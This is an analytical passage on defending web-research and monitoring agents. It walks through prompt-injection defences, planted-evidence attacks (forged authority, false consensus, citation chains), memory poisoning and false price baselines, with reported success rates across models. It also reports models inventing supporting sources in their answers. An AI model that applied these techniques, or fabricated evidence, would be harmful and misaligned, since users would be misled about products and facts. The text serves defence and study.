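Developers can train a model to resist planted instructions. OpenAI built an attacking model, GPT-Red, rewarded it for finding successful attacks, and then trained its main models on the attacks it produced. On OpenAI's own tests of indirect injection, the share of attacks that succeeded fell eighteenfold, from 3.77 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21 per cent for Astra. On Gray Swan's attacks, it fell only about threefold, from 27.0 to 8.5 per cent. OpenAI's internal tests also use GPT-Red, so part of the larger gain may come from Astra's training on that attacker's style. The two models also differ in other ways, so the whole improvement cannot be credited to this training.

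A model's resistance to one set of attacks may reveal little about its resistance to another. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that, of the three versions of GPT-5.6, the smaller Luna was the most resistant in OpenAI's indirect prompt-injection tests, at 2.94 per cent, and Sol the least, at 3.77. The order was reversed on the Gray Swan test in Anthropic's report, with Luna at 43.9 per cent and Sol at 20.0. Training a model to resist attacks may also make it less useful. If it learns to distrust commands too broadly, it might ignore a shop's instruction to choose a frame size and report the wrong price.

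An input classifier is a separate program that scans text for signs of injection before the main model reads it. Anthropic uses classifiers along with other safeguards in its browser extension, and tested the combination against an attacker that tries and mixes many known techniques. Anthropic reports that 8.0 per cent of the attacks Opus 4.5 encountered succeeded against the model alone, compared with 7.6 per cent with the original safeguards and 1.4 per cent with improved ones. For Sonnet 4, the rate fell from 13.8 to 2.0 per cent. The benefit can be much smaller against a very persistent attacker. With Opus 4.6, safeguards reduced the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts only from 78.6 to 57.1 per cent.

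The main drawback of a classifier is false alarms. Suppose it wrongly flags one clean page in a thousand. Khodayari and colleagues found an injection on about one page in 124,000, so on pages like those in their archive, the classifier would raise about 124 false alarms for each real injection. In the desk firm's 7,300 page readings a year, it would wrongly flag about seven. That is tolerable if the agent reports each skipped page, but harmful if it drops a rival from the comparison without saying so. Articles that quote an injection to warn about it are especially likely to trigger false alarms.

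Software can also mark untrusted text to distinguish it from the user's request. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* mentions Microsoft's version, called spotlighting. The software may, for instance, put a special character between all the words of a page and tell the model that text in this form is data. Changing the mark each time makes it hard for an attacker to forge. Marking takes little computing power, although heavily altered text can be harder for a model to read. But it works only if the model treats the marked text as data, so Chaikin and Sahib advise treating the model's output as potentially unsafe even when the browser separates the two kinds of text.

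A more radical approach fixes the plan before the agent reads any untrusted text. CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich proposed in 2025, divides the work between two models. One receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The other reads the untrusted pages but cannot use any tools, and returns only the values the program needs. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks the values against security rules before each action. Microsoft's FIDES, a related design, also tracks the origin of data.

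For the morning watch, the plan might be to open each of the 20 pages, extract the price, compare it with yesterday's and put the changes in a table. A comment on a forum page could not add the step "email the stock list to this address", because the program has no such step and the model reading the comment cannot send email. The design rules out this attack rather than only making it less likely to succeed. But an injection can still cause the model reading the page to return $599 instead of $549, and the program will then put $599 in the table.

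The guarantee also reduces flexibility. A fixed plan suits the morning watch but not the question about motor warranties, because the agent cannot know which brands to look up until it has read some pages. The plan could include a step such as "search for every brand that the pages mention", which would bar new kinds of action but let any page add a brand to the list. Pages regain influence over what the agent does as the plan leaves more open.

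Each defence has gaps, so developers combine several. Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* describes scanning pages and emails with classifiers, checking for injection again as the model reads, and using fixed rules to restrict the addresses the agent may open or send data to. These address rules and limits on the agent's permissions reduce the damage if an injection succeeds.

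### If no page could give an order

Google's model-level checks are meant to make Gemini treat web pages as "information to read, not instructions to follow". Even if a developer achieved this perfectly, concluding that web research is safe would still require several assumptions.

With a perfect boundary between instructions and web content, an agent would by definition obey only the firm and the developer. That boundary is harder to draw than it sounds, because a statement on a page can have the same effect as a command. An agent that believes the statement "Serious comparisons leave out single-motor desks" will drop the same desks as one that obeys an order to omit them.

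The argument also depends on whether an agent that obeys only the firm would stick to the firm's question. A competent agent mostly would. Pages would still influence what it searches for next, as they should in research.

The next premise is that such an agent would reach the answer that its pages support. To do this, the agent must read well and reason soundly, and no boundary can give it those abilities. Still, one can grant the premise for the sake of argument, since models keep getting better at both.

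The remaining premise, that an answer the pages support is safe to act on, is false. The false forum post about the motor contains no instructions, so even a perfect boundary would let it through. An agent that trusted the post might warn the firm against a good desk, despite obeying the firm, answering the right question and reasoning correctly from what it read.

Better engineering of the boundary cannot repair this. Write the agent's answer as

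y = f(u, d)

where u is again the request and d is what the pages contain. The boundary protects u, so nobody but the firm can change the task. But the firm sends its agent to the web precisely because it wants y to depend on d. If a rival cuts its price from $599 to $549, the report ought to change. An agent whose answer never changed with d would be immune to manipulation and useless for research. As long as the answer depends on the pages, people who write them have some influence over it.

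A perfect boundary between instructions and information would still be useful. It would keep the agent from obeying a forum comment that told it to send out a password. It would also make manipulation harder, because an attacker who wanted a brand omitted could not simply order the agent to leave it out. The attacker would have to make false claims, for example about the brand's motor, that other pages might contradict. But the boundary would not have stopped the false reviews of the Apollo-9, which it would have let through as information.

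## False evidence without instructions

Planted evidence is false or staged facts, reviews or sources that contain no instructions and work only if the reader believes them. The forum post about the motor burning out within two years is planted evidence if a rival's employee made up the failures. Staged material can be true, since a customer who was paid for a five-star review may really like her desk.

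Several other kinds of text can put the desk firm's agent off the same motor.

| Kind of text | Example | What would reveal the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Planted evidence | A rival's employee describes motor failures that never happened | The author's identity, or a test of the motor |
| Injection | A comment tells AI assistants to leave the motor out of their reports | The comment itself |
| Honest error | An owner blames the motor for a fault in her wiring | A test of the motor |
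| One-sided selection | A review site describes three real failures and omits 400 desks that still work | The complete failure figures |

Checking a page sentence by sentence doesn't reveal one-sided selection, because every sentence is true. Honest errors and planted evidence tend to spread differently. The owner with the faulty wiring probably posts once, and other owners make other mistakes. Someone paid to blame the motor can post in all five forum threads the agent reads.

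Hidden text can be either an injection or planted evidence, depending on what it says. Chen and colleagues hid two versions of a text in the code of an otherwise neutral page. One was an instruction to AI systems to present a certain product as an established option, and the other read like a research finding in the product's favour. Gemini 3 Flash endorsed the product for one of 44 questions after reading the instruction, and for eight after reading the false finding. Most of the 13 models in the study ignored both versions, but Gemini's results suggest that a model can learn to resist hidden commands without learning to resist hidden claims.

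### Ways to make a false claim look supported

A desk maker that wants to discredit a motor can publish a test report from an institute that does not exist, with a named engineer, a reference number and the layout of a technical paper. One page is enough, because the claim's credibility depends on the institute's apparent standing.

In a false consensus, several seemingly unrelated pages make the same claim. A trade body's briefing, a forum thread and a news article might all blame the motor without mentioning each other. The agent may then conclude that three people looked into the matter separately.

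A citation chain openly connects false sources. An invented institute publishes a report on a test that never took place, a review site cites the report, and a forum thread cites both. An agent that follows the links will find that every citation is accurate, although the whole chain depends on the invented test.

### Attack success across 13 models

Chen and colleagues compared these methods in a test called SearchGEO. It has 44 questions, 11 each on health, finance, law and consumer software, and for each question the researchers invented a product or service as the target to promote. The agent's first search always returned the planted pages among up to ten results, so the test measures how often agents endorse a target when they are almost certain to see those pages. A language model judged whether the final answer recommended the target, and a recommendation with caveats counted as a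 successful attack. The researchers also ran the questions without planted pages and, after correcting one error by the judge, found that no answer recommended a target.

| Planted material | Results replaced | Average success, 13 models | Success on Gemini 3 Flash | Failed attacks with a marked shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction | 1 | 0.3% | 2.3% | 2.5% |
| Hidden false finding | 1 | 2.4% | 18.2% | 2.7% |
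| False search snippet | 1 | 1.2% | 2.3% | 2.7% |
| Forged authority | 1 | 14.2% | 27.3% | 9.6% |
| False consensus | 3 | 24.8% | 72.7% | 8.8% |
| Authority with citations | 3 | 37.2% | 65.9% | 15.0% |

The false snippets in SearchGEO were less effective than those in the WARP experiments, where the agents had only snippets and any mention of the product counted as a success. In SearchGEO, the agents could usually also read the page's text, which never mentioned the product, and only a recommendation counted.

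Results varied more between models than these averages suggest. Across all six attacks, the success rate was 0.0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.8 per cent for GPT-5.4-mini, 12.5 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 31.4 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. Success rates also varied by subject. Authority with citations succeeded in 65.7 per cent of cases about consumer software, such as password managers, but in only 18.2 per cent of cases about finance. A question about desks seems closer to the software questions, since models are less likely to be cautious about recommending a product than about giving investment advice.

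The two most resistant models avoided endorsing the target in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often pointed out that the planted pages looked coordinated and answered from the remaining results. GPT-5.4-mini searched only 1.36 times per question on average, which suggests that it relied mostly on what it had learned in training. Its resistance did not carry over to a separate test involving install commands. DeepSeek V4 Pro searched 4.90 times per question and still endorsed the target in 9.1 per cent of cases, so frequent searching does not guarantee resistance.

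Chen and colleagues also varied the number of planted sources in tests on Gemini 3 Flash. With a false consensus, one source succeeded in 39 per cent of cases, two distinct sources in 55 per cent and three in 77 per cent. Citation chains followed the same pattern. Showing the model up to three copies of the same institutional page changed little, and moving three planted results from the top of the list to the middle or bottom had no statistically significant effect. The model apparently discounted repetition of the same page but gave full weight to each distinct source making the same claim. These tests covered only the most vulnerable model, so adding sources may have less effect on others.

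GPT-5.4-mini wrote the planted pages, so its writing style could have affected the results. When Claude Opus 4.7 rewrote a sample of the pages, at most one of GPT-5.4-mini's 308 results changed. That check covered only one of the 13 models, and that model was resistant.

### Influence that the success rate misses

An attack can change an agent's answer without winning a recommendation. The desk firm's agent might decline to recommend a rival's desk but repeat the rival's claim about motors as a reason to avoid another brand. To measure such shifts, Chen and colleagues had a language model score each answer from 0 (in line with a correct reference answer) to 1 (fully in line with the attacker's aim). They subtracted the score that the tested model's answer to the same question received without planted pages.

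The last column of the table gives the share of failed attacks that moved the answer by at least 0.3. It reached 15.0 per cent for authority with citations. Some of this is probably ordinary variation between two runs. Hidden instructions almost never worked, so the 2.5 per cent of their failures that show a shift of that size give a rough estimate of this variation. The rates for forged authority, false consensus and citation chains are well above 2.5 per cent. Even Claude Sonnet 4.6, with no successful attack in 264 cases, had eight marked shifts.

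On average, though, failed attacks barely changed the answers, and some made a model more cautious. The hidden influence is therefore concentrated in a minority of answers, which the desk firm could not identify by looking for recommendations of unfamiliar brands.

Asking the agent whether its own answer looks credible would not help much. For the questions on consumer software, each model rated its own answers from 0 to 1, and so did GPT-5.4-mini, which was not told whether an attack had taken place. After successful attacks, the models rated their answers 0.61 on average, while GPT-5.4-mini rated them 0.30. After failed attacks, the two ratings nearly agreed, at 0.80 and 0.75. Models seem to overrate their answers most when they have accepted false evidence.

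### The same lie in three presentations

SearchGEO's attacks differ in method, wording and number of pages. Bi and colleagues kept more of these factors constant in a test called HAE-GEO. They gave agents 120 questions about everyday goods and services, such as sunscreen, power banks and children's shoes. Half asked for a comparison or recommendation, and half asked the agent to verify something, such as whether a brand was reliable. The agents searched a closed collection of 72,039 genuine web pages, to which the researchers added 770 pages promoting 154 invented brands, five per brand.

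For each question, the invented brand and the false claim about it stayed the same while the presentation became more sophisticated:

- At level 1, a page simply asserts the claim with little support, typically in a personal or community post.
- At level 2, the claim sits inside a plausible buying guide, ranking or review, among information that is partly true.
- At level 3, the claim comes with ratings, certificates, test reports and customer feedback, spread over several kinds of page.

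The planted pages replaced one another from level to level, so the number available never changed. Bi and colleagues counted a run only if the agent had actually seen the invented brand on a planted page or in its search listing:

rate = runs with exposure and endorsement ÷ runs with exposure

These are the rates under the study's standard prompt, without the extra warnings that it also tried.

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
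|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.7% | 38.6% | 51.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | 47.6% | 46.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 37.5% | 32.3% | 35.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 35.9% | 37.7% | 43.8% |
| MiniMax M3 | 43.8% | 37.7% | 40.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% | 50.0% | 60.9% |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 59.4% | 63.8% | 65.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 26.6% | 45.2% | 31.7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 59.7% | 59.3% | 69.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 53.1% | 67.7% | 64.5% |

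The average over the ten models rises from 43 per cent at level 1 to 48 per cent at level 2 and 51 per cent at level 3. Eight models did worse at level 3 than at level 1, but only three got worse at every step. Most of the differences for individual models are too small to mean much. Judging from the percentages, each model had only about 60 exposed runs per level, which gives a rate near 50 per cent a margin of error of about plus or minus 12 points. Claude Opus 4.8's rise of 22 points is the largest in the table and the hardest to attribute to chance.

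Better presentation of the false evidence reduced detection more than it increased endorsements. A language model scored each agent from 0 to 2 on how well it recognised that the evidence was unreliable. The average score fell from 1.02 at level 1 to 0.33 at level 3, while endorsements rose by eight points. An agent can leave out an invented brand because it prefers another, without noticing that the praise was false. If the desk firm's agent does this, its report won't contain a warning, and the agent may accept the false claim next time.

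In only about 2 per cent of exposed runs, the agent searched for independent confirmation of the invented brand and then opened a new, genuine page with substantial content.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The gap between 0.0 per cent for one Claude model and 51.6 per cent for another might suggest that one of the studies has gone wrong. The obvious explanations for the gap are weak, because both studies promote invented brands and count lukewarm recommendations as successes.

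The choice of attacks to average explains more of the disagreement between SearchGEO and HAE-GEO. SearchGEO's overall rate averages six attacks, three of which (the hidden instruction, hidden finding and false snippet) rarely worked on any model. DeepSeek V4 Flash, the only model in both studies, has an overall rate of 20.1 per cent in SearchGEO, but its average over only forged authority, false consensus and citation chains is 39.4 per cent. Its average over HAE-GEO's three levels is 39.1 per cent, so the two studies nearly agree on this model. Counting only runs in which the agent saw the planted pages makes little difference, because SearchGEO placed its pages in the first search.

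The gap remains for the Claude and GPT models, since removing the weak attacks leaves Claude Sonnet 4.6 at zero. The studies tested different versions of the models, and several features of HAE-GEO may make it a harder test. Its published questions name the invented brand, such as by asking whether a certain power bank is any good, so the agent has to discuss the brand, and a search for the name can return all five planted pages. SearchGEO's published example is a question about supplements for type 2 diabetes, which the agent can answer well without mentioning the target, and at most three of its ten results are false. Bi and colleagues also described the search tool to the agents as a private knowledge base, which may make its contents seem more trustworthy than the open web.

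In one of their published runs, false evidence misled Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model that resisted every attack in SearchGEO. The user asked which of three brands of children's shoes to choose. Two of the brands were invented, and the model reported that it could find reliable information only about those two. It then recommended choosing between them by the child's age, based on two apparently independent comparisons. A single run cannot give a success rate, but this one shows that the model's resistance in SearchGEO does not extend to every attack.

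### Genuine reviews with a false name

Luo and Chen (2026) test the same model on a larger scale in *One Polluted Page Is Enough*. Their benchmark, FORGE, covers 225 products in 15 categories, from phones to restaurants. For each product, they saved ten pages from a live search. They replaced the most prominent real brand in the top three pages with an invented one and left the surrounding text alone, so mostly real praise now described a product that did not exist. The models had to answer from the ten pages without searching further.

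The 12 models named the invented brand in 13.3 to 73.8 per cent of their answers, almost always as a recommendation. They ranked it first in 57 per cent of the answers that named it. The main test was in Chinese, but in a smaller English test, eight of the 12 models had rates within ten percentage points of their Chinese rates.

The next table compares these results with those of the other two studies. The SearchGEO column shows the average for the three evidence attacks that worked, and the HAE-GEO column shows the average for the three levels.

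| Model | SearchGEO | HAE-GEO | FORGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | – | 49.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | 40.0% | – |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.5% | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 42.6% | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.3% | – | 13.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.2% | – | 40.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 39.4% | 39.1% | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.4% | – | 51.6% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash swap positions between the two rankings. Sonnet may have done well in SearchGEO because it spotted coordinated promotion, and a genuine review with one name changed shows few signs of that. Gemini 3 Flash may have relied on the brands it already knew. Neither study tested these explanations. Whatever the reason, the desk firm can't choose a safe model from only one of these rankings, because an attacker can use the method that ranking didn't test. None of the three studies included Claude Opus 5.5 or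 GPT-6 Astra, so the newest models may do better.

Invented brands seem to succeed much less often when the model has prior knowledge of the market. They succeeded in 81.7 per cent of answers about restaurants but in 22.8 per cent of those about phones and computers. Luo and Chen also asked six of the models to name brands without giving them any pages. Invented brands did worse in categories where the models largely agreed on the real ones (correlation −0.65). This fits the WARP results on obscure supplements. A model that can list the main phone makers has a reason to doubt a new one, but it may have no such knowledge of desk-motor makers.

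A single altered page succeeded in up to 27 per cent of cases when it ranked first, but in only 1 to 4 per cent when it ranked lower. SearchGEO found no such effect of position, but its agent saw three planted results and could keep searching. First place is also unusually open to outsiders. In Luo and Chen's searches, 52 per cent of top results were on forums, blogs and other sites where any account holder can publish.

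Models also made up supporting evidence. Both Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro recommended an invented brand of screen protector, with phrases such as "frequently recommended in V2EX-style technical communities" (V2EX is a Chinese technology forum). The altered pages contained no such claims. Answers that recommended an invented brand used 1.5 to 11 times as many such phrases as answers that did not. If the desk firm saves a report like this, its archive will contain evidence that the model made up.

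The studies conflict on whether reasoning at length before answering helps a model. Luo and Chen turned this reasoning off in two small models, and their rates fell by 18 and 9 points. Bi and colleagues turned it on in Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-27B, and under the standard prompt their rates fell by 10 and 16 points. The studies used different models, and they also differed in what a model could do when it had doubts. HAE-GEO's agents could open another page, while FORGE's models could only keep reasoning about the pages they had. FORGE's results also hint that brief reasoning is the problem, since models reasoned about six times as long when they noticed and rejected the invented brand as when they accepted it.

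### Planted pages that link to one another

An agent checking a claim about a product may follow a link or search for the product by name. In *EcoGEO*, Ye, Mao and colleagues (2026) built planted pages for agents to find when they make such checks. An entry page in the style of a buying guide introduces an invented product and links to six others: an official site, a review, an expert article, a news report, a forum thread and a social media post. All of them draw on one product description, so their details agree.

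Ye and colleagues compared this arrangement with six planted pages of the same types, optimised separately and not linked. In both cases, the agent's first search returned nine ordinary Google results and one planted page, always in fifth place. The linked pages led to more recommendations from all three models on both sets of questions, by 4 to 28 percentage points. The largest gain was for GPT-5.1, from 39.1 to 67.2 per cent. That result comes from only 64 questions, and the researchers did not report significance tests, so the consistent direction of the gains is better evidence than the size of any one gain.

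Part of the gain came before the agent had followed any link. On those 64 questions, GPT-5.1 opened the planted result after its first search 42.2 per cent of the time, compared with 20.3 per cent for the unlinked pages, probably because a buying guide looks like what a shopper needs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed no internal links on the same questions, yet its rate rose from 48.4 to 56.2 per cent. Links also had an effect of their own when the researchers made GPT-5.1 start from the entry page. Adding them raised its rate from 76.6 to 89.1 per cent on one set of questions and from 70.2 to 93.4 per cent on the other.

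An agent that searched for the invented product by name got more of the planted pages. This is reasonably realistic, because the only pages on the real web about a product that doesn't exist are those its inventor wrote. The desk firm's agent could run a separate search and open four more pages that agree on every detail because the same person wrote them all.

### What three agreeing reviews are worth

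Probability theory gives a standard for how much agreement should count. Suppose the desk firm thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a certain motor usually burns out within two years. Expressed as odds, that is 1 to 9. The agent then finds three reviews that blame the motor. If the reviews are independent, the odds change as follows:

odds after = odds before × L₁ × L₂ × L₃

Each L is how many times more likely that review is if the claim is true than if it is false. If every L is 3, each review triples the odds that the claim is true. The result depends on who wrote the reviews.

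| Origin of the three reviews | Calculation | Odds | Belief in the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three customers who each tested a desk | 1/9 × 3 × 3 × 3 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| One customer who posted her experience three times | 1/9 × 3 | 1 to 3 | 25% |
| One author who would have written them whatever the truth | 1/9 × 1 | 1 to 9 | 10% |

The customer who posted three times is honest, but her posts are evidence of only one motor failure. Sources can also depend on one another without anyone intending to deceive. If three review sites copy a warranty term from the same press release, the firm has only one source for it. Likewise, a review site that cites an institute's finding adds no evidence for it unless the site also tested a motor itself.

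A review is not evidence of a faulty motor if its author would have blamed the motor in any case, so the firm's estimate stays at its initial 10 per cent. The reviews don't show that the motor is sound either, because a paid author may happen to be right.

In practice, the firm seldom knows which row applies. Suppose that an honest reviewer blames the motor with a probability of 0.3 if the claim is true and 0.1 if it is false, which again makes L equal to 3. Let c be the chance that a rival has planted all the reviews, regardless of the truth. Three reviews that agree then multiply the odds by

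[(1 − c) × 0.3³ + c] ÷ [(1 − c) × 0.1³ + c]

If c is zero, this factor is 27 and belief reaches 75 per cent, as before. If c is 1 per cent, the factor drops to about 3.3 and belief to 27 per cent. At 5 per cent, belief is 14 per cent. A slight suspicion lowers belief so much because three honest reviewers would rarely all pick out the motor, even if it were bad, whereas a campaign always produces agreement.

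On these assumptions, with c still at 1 per cent, a fourth matching review lowers belief in the claim from 27 to 17 per cent, because four reviewers are even less likely than three to agree without a campaign. This would not hold for something that honest sources nearly always agree on, such as the price on a shop page. Gemini 3 Flash, in contrast, became steadily easier to persuade as Chen and colleagues added sources. That would be the right response to independent sources, but these all had the same author.

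Counting only sources from different kinds of site would not help the desk firm much either, because the false consensus in SearchGEO already combined an institution, a forum and a news article. Wenxin's long list of references on road bikes is an example of the same problem outside the laboratory.

Luo and Chen tried several simple remedies on FORGE. Telling models to be wary of unfamiliar brands and to look for agreement between sources raised the attack's average success rate by 10.5 points, perhaps because it drew attention to brands the models would otherwise have overlooked. Moving pages that anyone can write to the bottom of the list removed about a sixth of the false recommendations. A stricter rule, which accepted a brand only if it appeared on at least four of the ten pages, removed 90 per cent of the invented brands but also 63 per cent of the legitimate recommendations. It worked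 largely because the researchers had altered only three pages, and an attacker who knew the rule would alter a fourth.

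## Monitoring the same sources over time

The experiments on false evidence asked an agent a question and scored its answer. In monitoring, the people who write the pages get another chance to mislead the agent each day, and a false claim it accepts once can affect its reports for months.

### A source list that outsiders can guess

Someone who wants to mislead an agent doing one-off research has to guess which pages it will find. The pages on a monitoring list are easier to guess because they tend to be the ones anyone in the trade would choose, such as the largest shops, best-known review sites and busiest forum threads for standing desks. These lists can also be short. For *This could save us months of work*, Cifliku and Heuer (2025) interviewed eight investigative journalists in Germany, one of whom had to check around 18 websites regularly.

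Some monitoring software adds new sources to its own list. Kuehn, Nadermahmoodi and colleagues (2025), in *Bandit on the Hunt*, built a crawler for security teams that started from 17 pages and looked for more by following links and running searches. In one run it found 270 relevant domains. The crawler accepted a page if its text was similar enough to the starting pages, so it checked for relevance but not accuracy. Someone who guessed a few of the starting pages could write a false report that resembled them, although the study did not test this.

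Authors can also learn from failed attempts. A company that the desk firm watches can use the firm's public prices as feedback, much as publishers use search rankings. If a false claim about a motor hasn't affected those prices by Friday, the company can reword it over the weekend. Nachimovsky and colleagues note that these strategic edits are hard to distinguish from innocent updates.

### The risk over 90 days

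An agent that reads 20 pages a day makes 1,800 readings in 90 days. Suppose that each reading has a 0.1 per cent chance of misleading the agent, and that the readings are independent. The chance of at least one error is then

1 − 0.999¹⁸⁰⁰ ≈ 0.83

or about 83 per cent. The 0.1 per cent is an invented figure, but the calculation explains why an error rate that seems negligible for a single question may be too high for a daily watch.

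The assumption of independence is doubtful. If nobody has posted in a forum thread since yesterday, the agent reads the same text again, and the same model will usually interpret it the same way. At the extreme, each page either misleads the agent on all 90 mornings or never does, which leaves only 20 independent chances. If every page gets new text once a week, there are 13 chances per page, or 260 in all.

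| How long a page's text stays the same | Independent chances | Chance of at least one error | Average number of misleading readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 1,800 | 83% | 1.8 |
| One week | 260 | 23% | 1.8 |
| All 90 days | 20 | 2% | 1.8 |

The average number of misleading readings is the same in every row. When the text never changes, errors are rare, but each one recurs on all 90 mornings. A constant error may also be harder to notice because it never shows up as a change, whereas an error that lasts one day shows up as two sudden changes.

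A determined author can raise the risk again. Suppose 19 of the pages are harmless, but a rival's employee posts something new in one forum thread every morning, with a 2 per cent chance of success each time. The chance of at least one error in 90 days is 84 per cent, almost the same as when the risk was spread evenly over 20 pages. The firm could remove this risk by dropping the thread, but it would first have to identify it. If the employee learns from each failure, the daily chance will rise, so two months without an error are weak evidence about the third.

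### False baselines and slow drift

*SentinelBench* (Kunzler Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 monitoring tasks on ten simulated websites. Some agents had a waiting tool that saved a page's text as a baseline and compared a new copy with it every second. The language model judged only changed passages that it had not already judged. With GPT-5.4, the median cost per task was $0.23 with this tool and $1.17 when the agent could only pause for a set time and look again.

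This method saves money on the assumption that unchanged text needs no attention. If the forum thread already contained the false claim about the motor when the desk firm set up its watch, the claim is part of the baseline and won't appear in the list of differences. The firm may not learn of it until a moderator deletes the post, and the agent might then report the deletion as good news for the motor's maker.

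A false baseline can also make an ordinary price look like a price cut. If a rival raises the price of a $599 desk to $799 the day before the agent's first visit and then restores the old price, the agent will report a 25 per cent cut. Prices sometimes rise just before sales, too. According to BGR's *15% Of Black Friday Deals Were Actually Fake*, the price-tracking service PriceLasso found more than 25,000 products whose prices fell by at least 5 per cent during Black Friday and Cyber Monday, and 3,910 of the deals it tracked followed an increase just before the sale. More than half of those products cost more during the sale than a month earlier. An increase before a sale doesn't prove an intention to mislead, and independent sellers on the retailers' sites may have set some of the prices.

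The length of the comparison period also affects the result. IBTimes UK's *Cyber Monday Deals Mostly Fake* describes a study in which the campaign group Groundwork Collaborative examined 351 products from Amazon's published deal lists. During the sales, 9.4 per cent cost more than their lowest price in the preceding 30 days, but 26.8 per cent cost more than their lowest price in the preceding 90. Amazon disputes the sample and says some of the products were not deals. Regardless, extending the period cannot raise the earlier minimum price, so it never reduces the number of doubtful discounts found.

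Prices also fluctuate for ordinary reasons. Decodo, which sells data-collection tools, gathered prices six times a day for *How AI Will Change Black Friday for Businesses?* (2026). Three in ten price changes had reversed by the next check, about four hours later. The desk agent's six o'clock reading could therefore record a price that lasts only a few hours. A rival that knows when the agent visits could set such a price deliberately, at little cost, because few people buy desks at six in the morning.

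To avoid reporting every fluctuation, the firm might set an alert threshold. Suppose the agent reports a price pₜ only if it has moved by more than 3 per cent since the previous day:

|pₜ − pₜ₋₁| ÷ pₜ₋₁ > 0.03

A rival can raise the price of its $549 desk by 1 per cent a day, reaching $606 after ten days, without triggering an alert. If the agent kept the original $549 as its baseline, it would report the increase on the third day. But after any lasting price change, it would repeat the alert every morning until someone reset the baseline, and each reset could save a false price.

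Drift in wording is harder to measure. If a forum thread gains one complaint about the motor each week, no single day's change looks important, but after 90 days there are about 13 complaints. The agent's own summaries can drift too. If it compares each new summary only with the last one, "one owner reports a failure" can become "owners report failures" and then "a known fault" through small changes.

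### What the agent remembers

An agent that keeps notes between runs can still use a false forum post after a moderator deletes it, just as it can still use a false claim from the firm's archived reports. Researchers call the planting of misleading notes "memory poisoning". Microsoft caught companies attempting this by using "Summarize with AI" buttons to ask assistants to remember the companies as trusted sources.

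*MEMORY Wins All (2026)* separates two things that a memory-poisoning attack has to deliver: the biased content and an instruction to retain it. In a monitoring task, the firm may already have told the agent to remember what it finds, in which case the attacker only has to supply the biased content.

In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested two agents with long-term memory, OpenClaw and HERMES, on 3,240 cases. In each case, the agent received planted text in ordinary material such as a web page or an email. The researchers checked whether the agent had stored the attacker's message, then started a new session with a related request and checked whether the stored message influenced the response. Multiplying the two rates they report gives the share of all cases in which both happened.

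| Planted text | OpenClaw stored it | OpenClaw stored and used it | HERMES stored it | HERMES stored and used it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command to remember something | 18.3% | 8.1% | 42.7% | 36.8% |
| Command that takes effect after a likely reply from the user | 67.9% | 9.4% | 76.0% | 70.5% |
| The same claim repeated many times | 45.1% | 5.1% | 85.2% | 59.5% |
| False fact with no command | 8.3% | 0.5% | 64.5% | 27.2% |
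| Invented record of an earlier success | 31.7% | 3.7% | 73.3% | 26.0% |

The false fact is the closest match to the forum post, and one agent's rate for it is more than 50 times the other's. Both agents ran on the same language model, GPT-OSS-120B, so the difference comes from how they handle memory. HERMES stores information more freely and loads its notes automatically at the start of each session, whereas OpenClaw reads its notes only when it decides to search them. Automatic loading suits a monitoring agent, which needs its earlier findings each day, but it also reloads any errors saved with them.

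Repetition works because an agent that condenses a long history into notes tends to treat a repeated claim as important. A monitoring agent may create that repetition itself if it reads the same post every day and keeps the text of each visit in its history. Dash and colleagues did not test this. They used only one model, and in the web-browsing cases they gave the agent the page's text, labelled as external data, instead of having it browse. So the rates for a real monitoring agent could be higher or lower.

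Prompt injection detectors are of limited help. The best of the four in the study caught 84 per cent of the planted texts that had recognisable signs, such as commands or repetition, but only 43 per cent of those that didn't.

Some poisoned notes would also pass a person's inspection. *MemVenom* (2026) describes memories planted in web agents that have no effect until the agent sees a particular trigger, so the agent may behave normally for weeks. In *Is it my preference?* (2026), the planted post truthfully describes what its author's own user prefers, and the agent that reads it saves the preference as its own user's. A forum member's remark that "we never consider single-motor desks" could become the desk firm's purchasing policy. The paper also summarises an attack called Mem-Collusion, in which several individually harmless posts combine into a harmful memory. A daily watch would give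 an attacker plenty of time to post the pieces separately.

An attacker can also spend months earning trust. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026), a proposed defence for memory shared by several agents, considers a malicious agent that behaves well for a long period before writing false entries. It rates this as the hardest form of memory poisoning to detect. A forum account with a long record of accurate posts poses much the same problem for the desk firm.

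### A company that knows it is watched

A company can work out that someone is watching its prices even without checking its server log. *Web Price Extraction* (2026) describes research that estimated when sellers had adopted pricing software from how often their prices changed, by how much, and how fast they reacted to a competitor, all of which outsiders can see. A rival could apply the same method to the desk firm.

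Once the rival knows, it can choose its public statements for their effect on the firm. Economists call a statement cheap talk if it costs nothing to make and the listener can't verify it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's model of such statements, in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), fits a simplified version of the desk market. Suppose the rival already knows what it will charge next month, but as far as the firm knows, every price from $500 to $600 is equally likely. The desk firm wants to match the rival's price, while the rival wants the firm to charge $10 more than the rival does. Each side's loss grows with the square of the difference between the firm's price and the price that side wants the firm to charge.

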